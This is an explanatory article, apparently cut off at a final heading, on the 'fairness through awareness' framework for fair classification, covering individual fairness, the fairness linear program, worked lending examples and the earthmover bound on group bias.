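# Fairness through awareness and the learning of fair decision policies

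## What problem was "fairness through awareness" meant to solve?

Fairness through awareness is an approach to automated decision-making in which a rule counts as fair when people who are similar for the task at hand get similar chances of each outcome. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel, all computer scientists, proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper published in 2012 at the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. The paper borrows from differential privacy, which Dwork had earlier co-invented and which mathematically limits what a data release can reveal about any one person. The five researchers presented their work as the start of the formal study of fairness in classification, although Dino Pedreschi and colleagues had published on discrimination in data mining in 2008.

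Classification means sorting people or things into categories based on data about them. A bank sorts applicants into those it lends to and those it refuses, and an advertiser sorts web visitors by which advertisement to show them. The sorting rule is called a classifier. Whoever uses it prefers some results to others. A lender, for example, loses money on a default and forgoes interest when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Computer scientists express these preferences as a loss, a number that measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to give a particular person a particular outcome. Minimising loss does not limit how badly any group of people may be treated.

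A protected group is a set of people, defined for example by race or sex, whom the rule must not disadvantage. The law often specifies which characteristics define these groups. For US credit cards, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *What information is a card issuer not allowed to base decisions on* lists age, sex, marital status, race, color, religion and national origin. Disadvantage is harder to define. Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that any two applicants who are alike in the respects that matter for a loan have a similar chance of getting one.

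### The credit card case

The paper's main example came from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal article, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*. Emily Steel and Julia Angwin reported that the bank Capital One was using a tracking company, x+1, to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. When someone opened the card page, x+1 scanned the information passing between the visitor's computer and the site and looked up the computer's ZIP code. It then placed the visitor in one of 66 demographic segments drawn up by the consumer research firm Nielsen, searched for similar Capital One customers, and guessed which cards to offer.

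The Wall Street Journal had eight people try it. Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, was assigned to a segment named "White Picket Fences", with a median household income of $53,901, and saw some of the bank's least generous cards. Thomas Burney, a building contractor elsewhere in Colorado, was assigned to "God's Country", with a median income of $86,724, and saw a single card with an initial interest rate of 0% and no annual fee. Neither had typed in anything about themselves, and both thought the offer suited them.

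Suggesting products is legal, but an official at the Federal Trade Commission told the newspaper that steering minorities with solid credit into cards with higher rates could break the law. Capital One answered that visitors could apply for any card they liked and that it did not use x+1's data in lending decisions. x+1 said that none of its credit card services used gender, ethnicity or age data. The article did not show that anyone had steered customers by race, and eight testers were too few to settle the matter. Dwork and colleagues used the case to illustrate how steering might happen, and their paper rejects the kind of defence x+1 offered.

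### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

That defence assumes that a rule that doesn't use a person's race cannot discriminate by race. Dwork and colleagues call this fairness through blindness (later writers often say "unawareness"). It fails because other data can carry the same information, which is known as redundant encoding. Their example is "Gaydar", a student project at MIT that predicted from a man's Facebook friends whether he was gay. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), the two students worked out the pattern from 1,544 men who identified as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay, then applied it to 947 men who had not said. They could check the results only against 10 men they knew to be gay, and the program did worse on women and on bisexual men. This evidence is thin, and the paper itself calls the study somewhat informal, but better measurements have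 come since.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed the protected attribute from seven datasets common in fairness research and trained a model to recover it from the remaining data. They scored the model by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, 0.985 for ethnicity in a crime dataset, and 0.935 for sex in an income dataset. It was much lower for ethnicity in datasets on reoffending (about 0.69) and employment (about 0.68). How well removing the attribute hides it therefore depends a good deal on the data, and a decision-maker who never looks at the attribute cannot tell how well it is hidden.

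Redlining is the oldest well-known case. According to the Chicago History Museum, the term goes back to the 1930s, when the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation used racial criteria to colour-code maps of American cities by lending risk, often marking Black and poor white neighbourhoods in red. A lender who refuses everyone in a red district can discriminate by race without recording anyone's race or intending the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system, trained on twenty years of loans with no mention of skin colour, learns that people from one postal code tend to default and marks down everyone who lives there. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked five language models to set loan rates and found that large gaps in the interest rate remained when the applicant's race was replaced with the university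 attended.

Lenders can also delete proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), writing from the lender Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, says that firms typically remove any proxy they identify. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing strong proxies made models less unfair when the training labels were biased against a group. But removing proxies also reduces predictive accuracy, because the same feature often carries legitimate information about repayment, and a set of features can act as a proxy together when none of them does so alone. Dwork and colleagues argue that with months of browsing history, group membership may be spread across the whole record, leaving no single column to delete.

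### Statistical parity and its three failures

If nobody can clean the inputs, one could regulate the results instead. A bank could approve every applicant with the same probability. That would be perfectly fair and nearly useless to the bank, but it would have the attractive property of statistical parity, which means that each group receives each outcome at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 100 of them from a protected group, and the bank approves 40%. Under parity, it approves 40 people inside the group and 360 outside it. The approved applicants then have the same make-up as the whole pool, so an observer who learns that someone got a loan learns nothing about whether that person belongs to the group.

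Dwork and colleagues think parity is generally desirable and keep a place for it in their framework. They object that it fixes how many members of the group get the loan but not which ones. Carey and Wu (2022) write in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures of this kind give a guarantee to the "average" member of a group. "Fairness through awareness" describes three ways individuals can lose out while the rates stay equal.

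**Reduced utility.** Suppose a protected group steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its least talented towards economics, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among the economists. The employer can hire at equal rates from both populations and still choose the wrong people from the protected group, which harms both the group's gifted engineers and the firm. The error comes from ignoring which group each candidate belongs to, so a rule that is blind to group membership makes it too.

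A bank can satisfy parity and still create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it would rather not deal with the protected group, it can approve the required 40 members but pick those least likely to repay. When they default, the bank can use their record to justify turning the group away in future. The bank can also build up a bad record for the group through carelessness, by studying the majority's applications closely but approving members of the protected group at random.

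**Subset targeting.** Equal rates for a group do not guarantee equal rates for its subgroups. For example, an advertiser who must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else, but mainly wants to reach people with AIDS, can meet the requirement by showing the advertisement to most people with AIDS and skipping HIV-positive people without it. An advertiser can also show a product to members of a group who are likely to want it and to an equal share of outsiders who almost certainly do not. Exposure is then equal, but a click on the advertisement strongly suggests that the person belongs to the group.

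An appendix to "Fairness Through Awareness", the "Catalog of Evils", lists the practices the paper aimed to prevent. The first is blatant discrimination, where the rule tests for membership in a protected group and gives members a worse outcome. The second uses tests on other data that are equivalent in practice. The catalog also includes redlining and a broader form of it, which is cutting off business with any segment where the protected group is over-represented, even if its members are a minority there. The last two entries are the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism. In reverse tokenism, a bank could refuse one obviously better qualified applicant from outside the group, then cite that refusal to rebut every complaint of "you refused me because of my race".

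Parity works against redlining because it requires the people in each category to match the population as a whole. It does not work against reverse tokenism, because one refusal barely changes any rate. To object to that refusal, someone must be able to say that the rejected applicant closely resembled people the bank accepted.

### What "awareness" means

Dwork and colleagues therefore start from a similarity metric, a function that measures how different two people are for a particular task. A value of 0 means that they should be treated alike. The knowledge built into this metric is the "awareness" in the title. In the hiring example, a good metric would put the protected group's engineers closer to the majority's economists than to the majority's engineers. Constructing such a metric requires knowing who belongs to which group and how each group steers its students.

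"Fairness through awareness" requires that people who are similar for the task have similar chances of each outcome. The requirement is about chances because any fixed rule has a cut-off somewhere, and two nearly identical people can fall on either side of it. A randomised classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome. These probabilities can change gradually from one person to the next, and the metric limits the size of the change (a Lipschitz condition). Some real complaints of discrimination already compare similar people in this way. The paper cites a lawsuit against Wal-Mart that began when a woman learned that a man with the same job title and less experience was earning $10,000 a year more.

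Letting a model use protected attributes does not always favour the protected group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, compared risk estimates made with and without knowledge of race and gender. The informed model's estimates matched actual default rates in every group. Using it would have raised approvals for women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered them for Black borrowers by 3 points, but US fair lending law bars lenders from using such a model to approve loans. In this lender's data, ignoring race and gender was not the same as charging similarly creditworthy people similar prices.

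### Who does what

The framework splits the decision between parties so that the one with the commercial interest cannot make it unfair. An outside body sets the similarity metric, which Dwork and colleagues want to be public and open to debate and revision. They count justifying the metric among the hardest parts of their proposal. In the abstract of a talk on the paper, they add that many institutions already use similarity metrics but often keep them hidden.

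The vendor, here Capital One, wants people classified and does not need to be trusted. It states its loss to a trusted data owner, here x+1, which holds the personal data. The data owner assigns each visitor probabilities over a set of intermediate categories, which the paper calls archetypes, keeping the vendor's loss as low as the fairness metric permits. The archetypes could be the 66 Nielsen segments. The vendor then decides which card each archetype gets, using any method it likes, without inspection. Since the vendor acts only on the archetype, two visitors with nearly the same probabilities over archetypes have nearly the same chance of seeing any given card, whatever method the vendor uses. If a single bank plays both roles, its compliance division could assign the archetypes and its data miners could choose the cards.

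All of this depends on the data owner being honest. If the owner falsifies the data, there is no remedy, because the people the data describes cannot speak for themselves in the process. In the case that prompted the paper, the data owner would have been a company whose clients paid it between $30,000 and $200,000 a month, according to The Wall Street Journal.

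## How does the framework turn "treat similar people similarly" into an optimisation problem?

The principle involves two comparisons, one between people and one between the chances they get, and Dwork and colleagues put a number on each. They start with a set V of people and a set A of outcomes, such as approval and refusal. The randomised classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes, for example a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. The similarity metric supplies the distance d(x, y) between two people, and a separate distance, D, compares probability distributions. The classifier is individually fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

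D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. People far apart under the metric may have very different chances, but the condition does not require this, so many classifiers can satisfy it for the same metric. For example, a lender seeking customers with good credit and another seeking customers with poor credit could use the same metric of creditworthiness.

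The 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* still counts this among the most widely adopted definitions of individual fairness. It measures similarity only on non-sensitive features, whereas the original metric may also use group membership.

### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. Total variation adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes o and halves the sum:

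D(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

With only two outcomes, total variation is the difference in approval probability, so chances of 70% and 60% are 0.1 apart. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a distance of 1 or more between two people places no limit on how differently they can be treated. Whoever sets the metric must therefore scale it so that similar people are close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people close to 1.

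The relative distance, often written D∞, uses ratios instead and is the largest value of |ln(P(o)/Q(o))| over all outcomes o. If two people are d apart, no outcome may be more than e^d times as likely for one as for the other. A distance of 0.1 allows a ratio of about 1.1, and a distance of 3 allows a ratio of about 20. D∞ has no upper limit, so the metric can use any scale on which "much less than 1" means similar. Dwork and colleagues call it potentially the better choice for that reason.

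The difference between the two distances is clearest for rare outcomes. Suppose a bank shows its best card to one visitor with probability 1% and to another with probability 0.01%. Their total variation distance is 0.0099, which looks negligible, but the first visitor is 100 times as likely to see the card, and the relative distance is 4.6. The relative distance therefore suits rare outcomes that matter a great deal to those who get them, while total variation suits decisions like ordinary loan approval, where a difference of a few percentage points is small.

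For the same metric, the relative version is at least as strict, since total variation is at most 1 − e^(−D∞), which is at most D∞. Under the relative version, if one applicant has no chance of an outcome such as refusal, everyone at a finite distance from them must have no chance of it either, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### Why the rule has to use chances

Some fair classifier always exists, so the optimisation problem always has a feasible solution. A constant rule gives everyone the same distribution, so D is 0 for every pair and the condition holds whatever the metric. The rule may approve everyone, refuse everyone or toss the same coin for each applicant. It ignores everything the decision-maker knows, and the aim of the optimisation is to find a better fair rule.

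A yes-or-no rule without randomness is much more constrained. It gives two people either the same outcome, at total variation distance 0, or opposite outcomes, at distance 1. Any two people less than 1 apart under the similarity metric must therefore get the same outcome. If x is this close to y and y is this close to z, all three must get the same outcome, however far x is from z. In a population with people at every level of creditworthiness, such chains connect everyone, so the only fair rules without randomness are to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

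A small amount of randomness does not fully solve this problem. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) considered a decision-maker who picks one rule at random from a finite list of yes-or-no rules. If people fill a continuous range and at least one rule treats some of them differently from others, the condition fails for some pairs by about 1 divided by the number of rules. With 100 possible cut-offs, it fails by about 0.01. Exact fairness needs a continuous range of cut-offs, though in practice a long list comes close.

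Fixed thresholds also fail when applicants can respond to them. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, modelled people who can make an effort to raise their score once an institution announces its threshold. Those close enough to the threshold make the effort and get in, while those slightly further away find it too much and do nothing. The jump in outcomes moves down to the lowest score at which the effort is worthwhile, and two almost identical people on either side of that point also make very different amounts of effort. Zuo and Khalili proved that a random threshold removes the jumps in both outcomes and effort, provided that no narrow range of thresholds is too likely.

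Randomness has drawbacks. As Wu and colleagues point out, the same person can get different answers on different occasions, which many people would call unfair, and someone trying to cheat the system can keep applying until a draw goes their way. The Lipschitz condition only requires that similar people have similar chances, so their actual outcomes can still differ.

### The fairness linear program

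The decision-maker wants the fair classifier with the smallest expected loss. Finding it means solving a linear program, a problem of choosing numbers that minimise a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

The variables are the probabilities themselves. Write μ(x, o) for the probability that person x gets outcome o, and L(x, o) for the decision-maker's loss when that happens. With n people, the fairness linear program is to choose every μ(x, o) so as to minimise

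(1/n) Σₓ Σₒ μ(x, o) L(x, o)

subject to three sets of constraints:

- μ(x, o) ≥ 0 for every person and outcome;
- Σₒ μ(x, o) = 1 for every person;
- D(μ(x), μ(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people, where μ(x) is x's whole distribution.

The losses are known numbers, so the objective is a weighted sum of the variables. The first two constraints are plainly linear and only make sure that each person's numbers are probabilities. The fairness constraint does not look linear, but it becomes so with a little rewriting. In the relative version it amounts to

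μ(x, o) ≤ e^d(x, y) · μ(y, o)

for every outcome and for both orderings of each pair. The metric is given in advance, so e^d(x, y) is just a number multiplying a variable.

Total variation contains absolute values, which are not linear. The standard fix is to add a helper variable s for each pair of people and each outcome, with s ≥ μ(x, o) − μ(y, o) and s ≥ μ(y, o) − μ(x, o). Each helper is then at least as large as the absolute difference, and the fairness constraint requires half the sum of a pair's helpers to be at most d(x, y). With two outcomes, no helpers are needed, because it is enough to require that the difference between the two approval probabilities be at most d(x, y) in both directions.

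Fairness is a hard constraint, so the decision-maker cannot violate it, however much doing so would reduce the loss. Every linear program also has a dual, a related problem with the same optimal value. Dwork and colleagues later use the dual to work out when fairness between individuals also leads to equal treatment of groups.

### Three applicants

Suppose a, b and c apply to a lender. Approving a is worth +3 to the lender, approving b or c is worth −1, and a refusal is worth 0. The metric sets d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.2 and d(a, c) = 0.3. Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves only a and earns 3. But a's chance of approval is then 1 and b's is 0, and the metric permits these to differ by at most 0.1.

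Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the approval probabilities, and let D be total variation. The lender maximises 3p(a) − p(b) − p(c), which is the same as minimising a loss with the signs reversed. Whatever p(a) is, the lender wants the other two as low as possible, which means p(a) − 0.1 for b and p(a) − 0.3 for c. Those two differ by 0.2, exactly what the metric permits. The total is then

3p(a) − (p(a) − 0.1) − (p(a) − 0.3) = p(a) + 0.4.

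The total rises with p(a), even below 0.3, where p(c) stays at zero. The best fair rule therefore approves a with probability 1, b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.7, for a total of 3 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.4. Fairness reduces the lender's total by 1.6. The best fair rule without randomness approves all three and is worth only 1.

The cost falls as the distances grow. Here is the best fair rule when every distance is multiplied by the same factor:

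| Distances multiplied by | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | Worth to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

At a factor of 0, the distance between any two applicants is 0, so the lender must treat them all the same, and its best option is to approve everyone. At a factor of 10, a and b are 1 apart, and the lender gets the same result as it would without the constraint.

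The choice of D matters as much as the scale. With the original distances and the relative version of D, the best rule approves all three people with certainty and is worth 1. If the rule approves *a* with certainty, it must also approve the other two with certainty. Lowering *a*'s chance of approval to avoid this would lose the lender more than it saves.

In the total variation example, fairness raises b's and c's chances of approval, but it can instead lower a's. If approving a were worth only 1.5, the best fair rule would approve a with probability 0.3, b with probability 0.2 and c never, for a total of 0.25. The fairness condition limits how much approval probabilities can differ between people, while the lender's interests determine how high those probabilities are.

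The same constraint penalises prejudice. Suppose the lender dislikes b so much that it assigns a value of −1,000 to approving b, and again assigns +3 to approving a. It can still refuse b outright, but then it can approve a, the applicant most similar to b, with a probability of at most 0.1, so its total drops to 0.3.

Large populations show a smoother version of the pattern in the table. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice between two actions when people's features vary continuously and the payoffs depend linearly on them. Two people's probabilities of receiving a given action can differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them, so a larger L means a looser constraint. The best fair rule randomises only within a distance 1/L of the boundary where both actions have equal payoffs. Everywhere else it chooses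 the same action as the best unconstrained rule.

Once L is large enough, the payoff lost to fairness shrinks in proportion to 1/L², so doubling L cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. A larger L narrows the strip where the rule randomises and leaves inside it only the people for whom the choice of action matters least, and these two effects multiply. Strict fairness causes a large loss mainly when the metric places people with very different payoffs close together, as it does with a and b.

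Many real decisions also have a fixed number of places. If the lender had money for exactly one loan, the three probabilities would have to add up to 1, which is one more linear constraint. The best fair lottery would then select a with a probability of about 47%, b with 37% and c with 17%. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) covers the case where the metric is the difference between applicants' review scores. In the exact optimum for that case, an applicant's chance rises linearly with their score, cut off at 0 and 1, so no solver is needed.

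### Carrying out the draw

The program fixes each person's probability of getting a loan, but not how the draws for different people are related. Suppose b has a probability of 0.9 and c has 0.7. If the lender draws separately for each, they get different results 34% of the time, and 7% of the time c gets a loan and b does not. The lender can instead draw one number r between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose probability is at least r. Then b and c get different results only 20% of the time, which equals the distance between them, and c never gets a loan unless b does too.

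Wu and colleagues proved that no other way of turning the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions preserves fairness better than this shared threshold. But it can make the total number of approvals vary widely. If 1,000 applicants each have a 50% chance, a shared threshold approves all of them or none. Separate draws would approve close to 500, but they would give different decisions to about half of all pairs of identical applicants. Wu and colleagues also designed an intermediate method, which groups similar people before drawing and gives up a little fairness for a steadier total.

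### What happens after the classifier

Later processing of the outcome preserves fairness. If M satisfies the Lipschitz condition, then applying a further step f to M's outcome gives a combined rule that also satisfies it, even if f is random or chosen maliciously. This is true for either choice of D.

The chance that x sees a particular card is the chance that x lands in an archetype times the chance that people in that archetype see the card, summed over all archetypes. The second factor is the same for everybody. So if every archetype is at most e^d times as likely for x as for y, the card is also at most e^d times as likely for x as for y. Under total variation, the step from archetype to card can reduce the difference between two distributions but cannot increase it.

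This is why the vendor does not need supervision, provided that it sees only the archetype. If Capital One also looked up the visitor's ZIP code before choosing a card, the second factor would differ between people and the argument would fail.

### The same inequality as differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues observed that differential privacy is a special case of their condition. In differential privacy, a curator answers questions about a database and adds random noise to the answers. This process is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10%.

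The Lipschitz condition is exactly ε-differential privacy if V is the set of all possible databases instead of a set of people, the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records by which they differ, and we use the relative version of D. If the loss is the gap between the true answer and the noisy one, the fairness linear program finds the most accurate private mechanism.

The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) describes one line of research that finds privacy and fairness aligned and another, mostly concerned with group fairness, that finds them in conflict. Training a lending model with differential privacy limits how much any one training record affects the model, but not how differently the model treats two similar applicants, because the metric in differential privacy compares databases rather than applicants.

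Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues later generalised differential privacy similarly, extending its guarantee to general distances in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (2013). For instance, a phone can report a randomised location so that nearby places produce similar reports while distant cities remain distinguishable. *PAnDA* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) gives the optimisation problem for this task, which is the relative version of the fairness linear program with places instead of people.

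The program needs one variable for each combination of person and outcome, and one constraint for every ordered pair of people and every outcome. For 1,000 website visitors and 66 archetypes, that is 66,000 variables and about 66 million constraints. A yes-or-no loan decision for 1,000 applicants needs only about a million constraints. Location problems grow faster with size because there are usually as many possible reports as places. According to Liu and Qiu, most earlier methods handled at most 100 places and the best about 1,000, while their own approximation handled 5,000. *DISTA-LP* (Oluwole, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for solving the program on a single machine at about 500 places in its setting.

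Many of those constraints are redundant. In the three-applicant example, a gap of at most 0.1 between a and b and at most 0.2 between b and c implies a gap of at most 0.3 between a and c, so the lender could delete the third constraint without changing the answer. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) keeps only the constraints for a sparse network of pairs, called a spanner, in which the shortest route between any two places is longer than the direct distance by at most a small factor. Dividing the permitted distances by that factor preserves the guarantee for every pair but makes the rule slightly stricter.

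### A faster rule and the effect of dimension

The linear program finds the fair rule with the least loss but gives no general formula for that loss. To get such a formula, and to handle populations too large for a solver, Dwork and colleagues used the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced for differential privacy in 2007. The outcomes here are members of the population, and the mechanism matches each person x to a random person y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so closer matches are more likely. The loss is the distance d(x, y). The mechanism requires no optimisation, because each person's probabilities depend only on their distances to everyone else.

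The paper wrongly states that this mechanism satisfies the relative Lipschitz condition for d; the condition is guaranteed only for 2d. Moving from x to y can change the weight e^(−d) of each match by a factor of up to e^(d(x, y)), and dividing by the total of the weights can add the same factor again. Suppose x is at distance 1 from a cluster of ten identical people. Then x is matched to x with probability 21%, while anyone in the cluster is matched to x with probability 3.5%. The ratio is about 6, but a distance of 1 permits only 2.7.

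McSherry and Talwar's theorem, as *PCOR* (2021) restates it, includes the factor of 2. The fix is to halve the distance in the exponent, giving e^(−d(x, y)/2). *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) proves this corrected version for general metrics, and Oluwole and colleagues use the same form. In the cluster example, the correction lowers the ratio to about 2.5. The results on loss that follow still hold, with larger constants.

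The mechanism's performance depends on how crowded the space of people is, which Dwork and colleagues measure by its doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is at most k if 2^k balls of radius R/2 are always enough to cover everyone within radius R of a given person, for any R. On a line, two half-size intervals cover any interval, so the dimension is 1. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so a plane has a dimension of about 2.8. Roughly, the dimension counts the independent ways in which people can differ for the task. A metric based only on credit scores has dimension 1 at most, while one based on a long medical history could have a much higher dimension.

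If the doubling dimension is bounded and no two people are closer than some minimum distance, the average loss of the exponential mechanism is at most a constant that does not depend on the number of people. This is because the number of people at distance r from x grows no faster than a power of r, while the chance that the mechanism matches x with any one of them falls exponentially in r, which outweighs the growth. Dwork and colleagues note that many metrics in machine learning have small doubling dimension, unlike the databases of differential privacy.

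The constant grows at least exponentially with the dimension k. Dwork and colleagues show that some growth is unavoidable. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a population with a doubling dimension of order k in which every rule that satisfies the relative condition has an average loss of at least a fixed multiple of k. They place people at random on a high-dimensional sphere and suppose, for contradiction, that some fair rule has a much lower average loss.

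A typical person x then has about 4^k/10 others within distance k who are far from one another and whom the rule matches near themselves at least half the time. By the Lipschitz condition, x must be matched near each of them with probability at least e^(−k)/2. These events cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up, and since 4 is greater than e, the sum eventually passes 1. At k = 10 it is about 2.4. No probability can exceed 1, so no such rule exists. Dwork and colleagues left open whether anyone could narrow the gap between the linear lower bound and the much steeper upper bound.

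### A known population and a known metric

This program assumes that the decision-maker has the complete metric. Each distance enters as a fixed number, and solving the program does not reveal whether that number is wrong. If someone records d(a, b) as 0.2 when the right value is 0.1, the lender approves b with probability 0.8 and earns an extra 0.1. The solution satisfies the program's constraints but violates the true fairness condition.

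It also assumes a known set of people. Dwork and colleagues take V to be the real individuals to be classified, and mention only in a remark that a classifier built from a sample would still have to be extended to everyone else. Each person's result depends on who else is in V. If two more applicants identical to c join the three above, the best fair rule lowers a's chance of approval from 100% to 30%, b's from 90% to 20% and c's from 70% to zero, because raising a's chance means raising c's too, and the loss from approving applicants like c is now three times as large. Without a fairness constraint, the lender would approve a and refuse the rest in both cases. Xue and colleagues make the same point about large populations, where even someone who knew every payoff could not find the best fair rule without also knowing how people are distributed near the decision boundary.

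The optimum of the program is still useful to a decision-maker who lacks this information, because it provides a benchmark, the best result that any rule meeting the constraint can reach. For the lender with the original three applicants it is 1.4, so a learned fair rule that earns 1.3 falls short by 0.1. Comparing the rule with the unconstrained optimum of 3 would wrongly attribute the loss caused by the fairness constraint to the learner. Xue and colleagues judge their learning algorithm by its total shortfall from the best Lipschitz-fair rule. At each update, the algorithm solves the fairness linear program for the people it has seen so far.

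## When does fairness between individuals also equalise groups?

The fairness linear program limits how differently any two people can be treated, but has no separate constraint on groups. A lender can satisfy it and still approve one group far more often than another, if the two groups are far enough apart under the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large the difference between groups can get, and proposed a separate method for groups so far apart that individual fairness does little to equalise them.

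When a decision is either approval or refusal, a group's approval rate is the average of its members' approval probabilities. Dwork and colleagues define the bias between two groups, S and T, as the largest gap in approval rates that any individually fair rule can produce. This is a worst case, since a rule that gives everyone the same chance produces no gap, however different the groups are. But a regulator may want to know how far apart a decision-maker could deliberately push the rates with an individually fair rule.

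We can consider only two outcomes without loss of generality. If a rule has many outcomes, such as the 66 archetypes, we can merge the outcomes that are more common in S into one and the rest into another. The merged rule is still fair because merging is a form of later processing. The gap between the groups on either merged outcome equals the total variation distance between their original outcome distributions.

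### The earthmover theorem

The earthmover distance between S and T treats each group as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1, spread over the positions its members occupy under the metric d. Moving a mass m over a distance r takes m × r units of work, and the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape S's pile into T's. Formally, a transport plan specifies the amount h(x, y) ≥ 0 to move from x to y, for every pair of positions. The amounts leaving x must add up to S's share at x, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to T's share at y. The earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

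Dwork and colleagues proved that, when total variation measures the difference in treatment, the bias between two groups is at most the earthmover distance between them. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the bias equals the earthmover distance.

The upper limit has a short proof. A transport plan also defines a coupling, which pairs members of S with members of T so that the pair (x, y) has probability h(x, y). Within each pair, the approval probabilities differ by at most d(x, y). The gap between the groups' approval rates is the average difference across the pairs, so it cannot exceed their average distance. This holds for every coupling, so the gap is at most the smallest average distance of any coupling, which is the earthmover distance.

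Showing that some fair rule reaches the limit takes linear programming duality. Let S(x) and T(x) be the groups' shares at x. The most unequal fair rule is the solution to this problem: choose approval probabilities p(x) to maximise

Σ S(x) p(x) − Σ T(x) p(x)

subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every ordered pair. Ignore for a moment the requirement that no p(x) exceed 1. The dual problem then has one variable h(x, y) for each of these constraints, and it describes shipping goods at the lowest cost. Positions with more of S than of T have a surplus, positions with more of T have a shortage, and shipping one unit from x to y costs d(x, y). Because a metric obeys the triangle inequality, a detour never beats the direct route, so the cheapest shipment costs exactly the earthmover distance. The two problems have the same optimal value, so some choice of p(x) produces a gap of that size.

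As probabilities, these numbers must also lie between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every p(x) changes neither the gap nor the differences between people, so we can set the lowest p(x) to 0. If no distance exceeds 1, the highest is then at most 1. If some distances do exceed 1, we can replace each of them with 1. This leaves the set of fair rules unchanged because total variation cannot exceed 1, and the theorem then gives the exact bias.

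The same kind of equality holds for other ways of comparing groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) uses a different family of tests, and the largest gap they can detect equals a different distance between the groups.

### An example with two score levels

Suppose the metric depends only on a credit score with two levels, low and high, which are 0.5 apart. In group S, 90% of people have the low score, and in group T, 30% do. Turning S's distribution into T's means moving 60% of the mass from low to high, so the earthmover distance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The two groups' approval rates under a fair rule can therefore differ by up to 30 percentage points.

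A lender reaches that limit when high scorers' probability of approval is 0.5 higher than low scorers'. If it approves no low scorers and half the high scorers, the approval rate is 5% in S and 35% in T. If it approves half the low scorers and all the high scorers, the rates are 55% and 85%. The theorem limits the difference between the rates, which is 30 points in both cases, but not their ratio. A member of T is seven times as likely as a member of S to get a loan in the first case, and about one and a half times as likely in the second.

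The relative version of the Lipschitz condition is stricter, so the earthmover distance is still an upper limit but may be a loose one. In this example, the most unequal rule approves about 38% of low scorers and 62% of high scorers, which produces a gap of about 15 points between the groups. Dwork and colleagues left open whether an exact formula exists for the relative version.

### Groups that lie far apart

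Individual fairness thus guarantees near-equal rates only when the groups have nearly the same distribution under the metric. Dwork and colleagues examine a case where the distributions differ. Suppose 1,000 people visit a credit card site, and 100 of them belong to S. The metric reflects something like creditworthiness and splits the visitors into two clusters. For simplicity, assume the distance is 0 between people in the same cluster and 1 between people in different clusters.

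| | Weaker credit | Stronger credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group S | 90 | 10 |
| Group T | 90 | 810 |

The earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. A vendor can show a card with good terms to the stronger cluster and one with worse terms to the weaker cluster, so that 90% of T but only 10% of S see the better card. This seems fair in one way, since people who are better able to repay get a better offer. But S makes up half of those who see the worse card, although it is only a tenth of all visitors. A vendor hostile to S could replace the worse card with a message designed to drive people away. The vendor would then lose 90% of S and only 10% of T while still satisfying the Lipschitz condition.

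Adding statistical parity as a constraint prevents this but removes the vendor's useful options. Let p be the chance of seeing the better card in the weaker cluster and q the chance in the stronger one. The Lipschitz condition requires each of these chances to be the same for both groups. The overall chance of seeing the better card is then 0.9p + 0.1q in S and 0.1p + 0.9q in T, and the two are equal only if p = q. Every visitor must therefore have the same chance of seeing the better card, so the vendor cannot use what it knows about creditworthiness.

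### Fair affirmative action

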